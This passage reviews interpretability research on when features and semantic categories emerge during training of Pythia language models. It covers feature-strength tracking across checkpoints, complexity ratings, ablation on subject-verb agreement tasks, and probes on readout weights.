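Here σ sets weak features to zero, E_t and D_t are matrices, and b and b_t are constants. Training reduces the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the product of each feature's strength and the length of its column in D_t. If a feature isn't useful at some checkpoint, the penalty shrinks its column there almost to zero, so the column's length shows when the feature is present. As a check, Ge and colleagues trained linear probes to detect when each feature was active. Probe error tended to be smaller when the column was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87.

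Some features existed in the untrained network and gradually faded. Most others began to form around update 1,000, when feature directions also turned nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions. Some features formed suddenly and others slowly. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, features that depend on the previous token appeared mostly between updates 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features between 10,000 and 100,000.

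To test whether complex features generally come later, Ge and colleagues had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rate 100 features for complexity from 1 to 5. The correlation between a feature's rating and when it was strongest was 0.31, so complexity accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in timing.

On this scale, a specific feature can be simpler than a coarse one. A feature for a single word scores 1, one for words of the same class scores 2, and one for a theme that unites varied contexts scores 5. A model that learns simple features first could therefore learn individual words before categories. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) reports roughly this order in a model of English and Japanese, with features for particular tokens appearing before features for more abstract concepts. This is compatible with Jian and Manning's findings, since a network can separate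 classes of verbs in its predictions before a dictionary finds a distinct feature for each class. But it counts against assuming that language models always learn from coarse to fine.

Ge and colleagues also tested whether the features affected performance. In one task, the model had to choose "are" over "is" after a phrase such as "The teachers near the desk". They estimated each feature's contribution, then removed either the most important features or all the others. Across checkpoints and tasks, removing a few tens of features was enough to disrupt performance, and keeping only a few tens was enough to restore it. Features for plural nouns emerged before features that mark the end of the intervening phrase. The main contributors also changed during training, so similar performance at two checkpoints may depend on different features.

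The tasks concerned grammar and repeated patterns, so these experiments do not show that the model used a category such as "animal". To test that, a researcher could adapt the removal test for image classifiers. They would remove an animal feature from the language model and track the total probability it assigns to animal words, instead of cross-group errors.

The loss already falls fast before update 1,000, when few of the later features exist. Ge and colleagues found that the model's unigram and bigram statistics quickly came to match those of real text. The loss also approached the lowest value that unigram and bigram predictors can reach, which suggests that the model was doing little more than such predictors do. The matching statistics alone would not show this, because a perfect model's predictions, averaged over all contexts, would also match those of real text.

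### Categories in the output weights

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, found semantic categories forming at about the same time in the readout, the weights that turn the last layer's activity into scores for tokens. They trained linear probes on each token's row of these weights to recognise 35 broad WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals. The categories became readable between roughly updates 512 and 1,600 of Pythia's 143,000. To check that the probes were not just using word frequency or length, they compared them with probes given only this information and with probes for random sets of similar tokens.

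This is more direct evidence of early semantic categories than any n-gram comparison, but it concerns the weights rather than the model's predictions in context. It also doesn't show whether the broad categories formed before the distinctions within them.

The readout can also delay the appearance of a concept in the model's answers. At update 1,000, a one-billion-parameter Pythia model gave "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". When He and colleagues applied the final checkpoint's readout to the same activity, "are" became more probable. In small models trained from scratch, raising only the readout's learning rate shortened the delay before the answers matched what a probe could already read, with little effect on the final loss. A researcher who finds that the group gain starts to rise at update 1,000 should therefore repeat the calculation with the final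 readout and fit a probe to the last layer, in case the distinction formed earlier.
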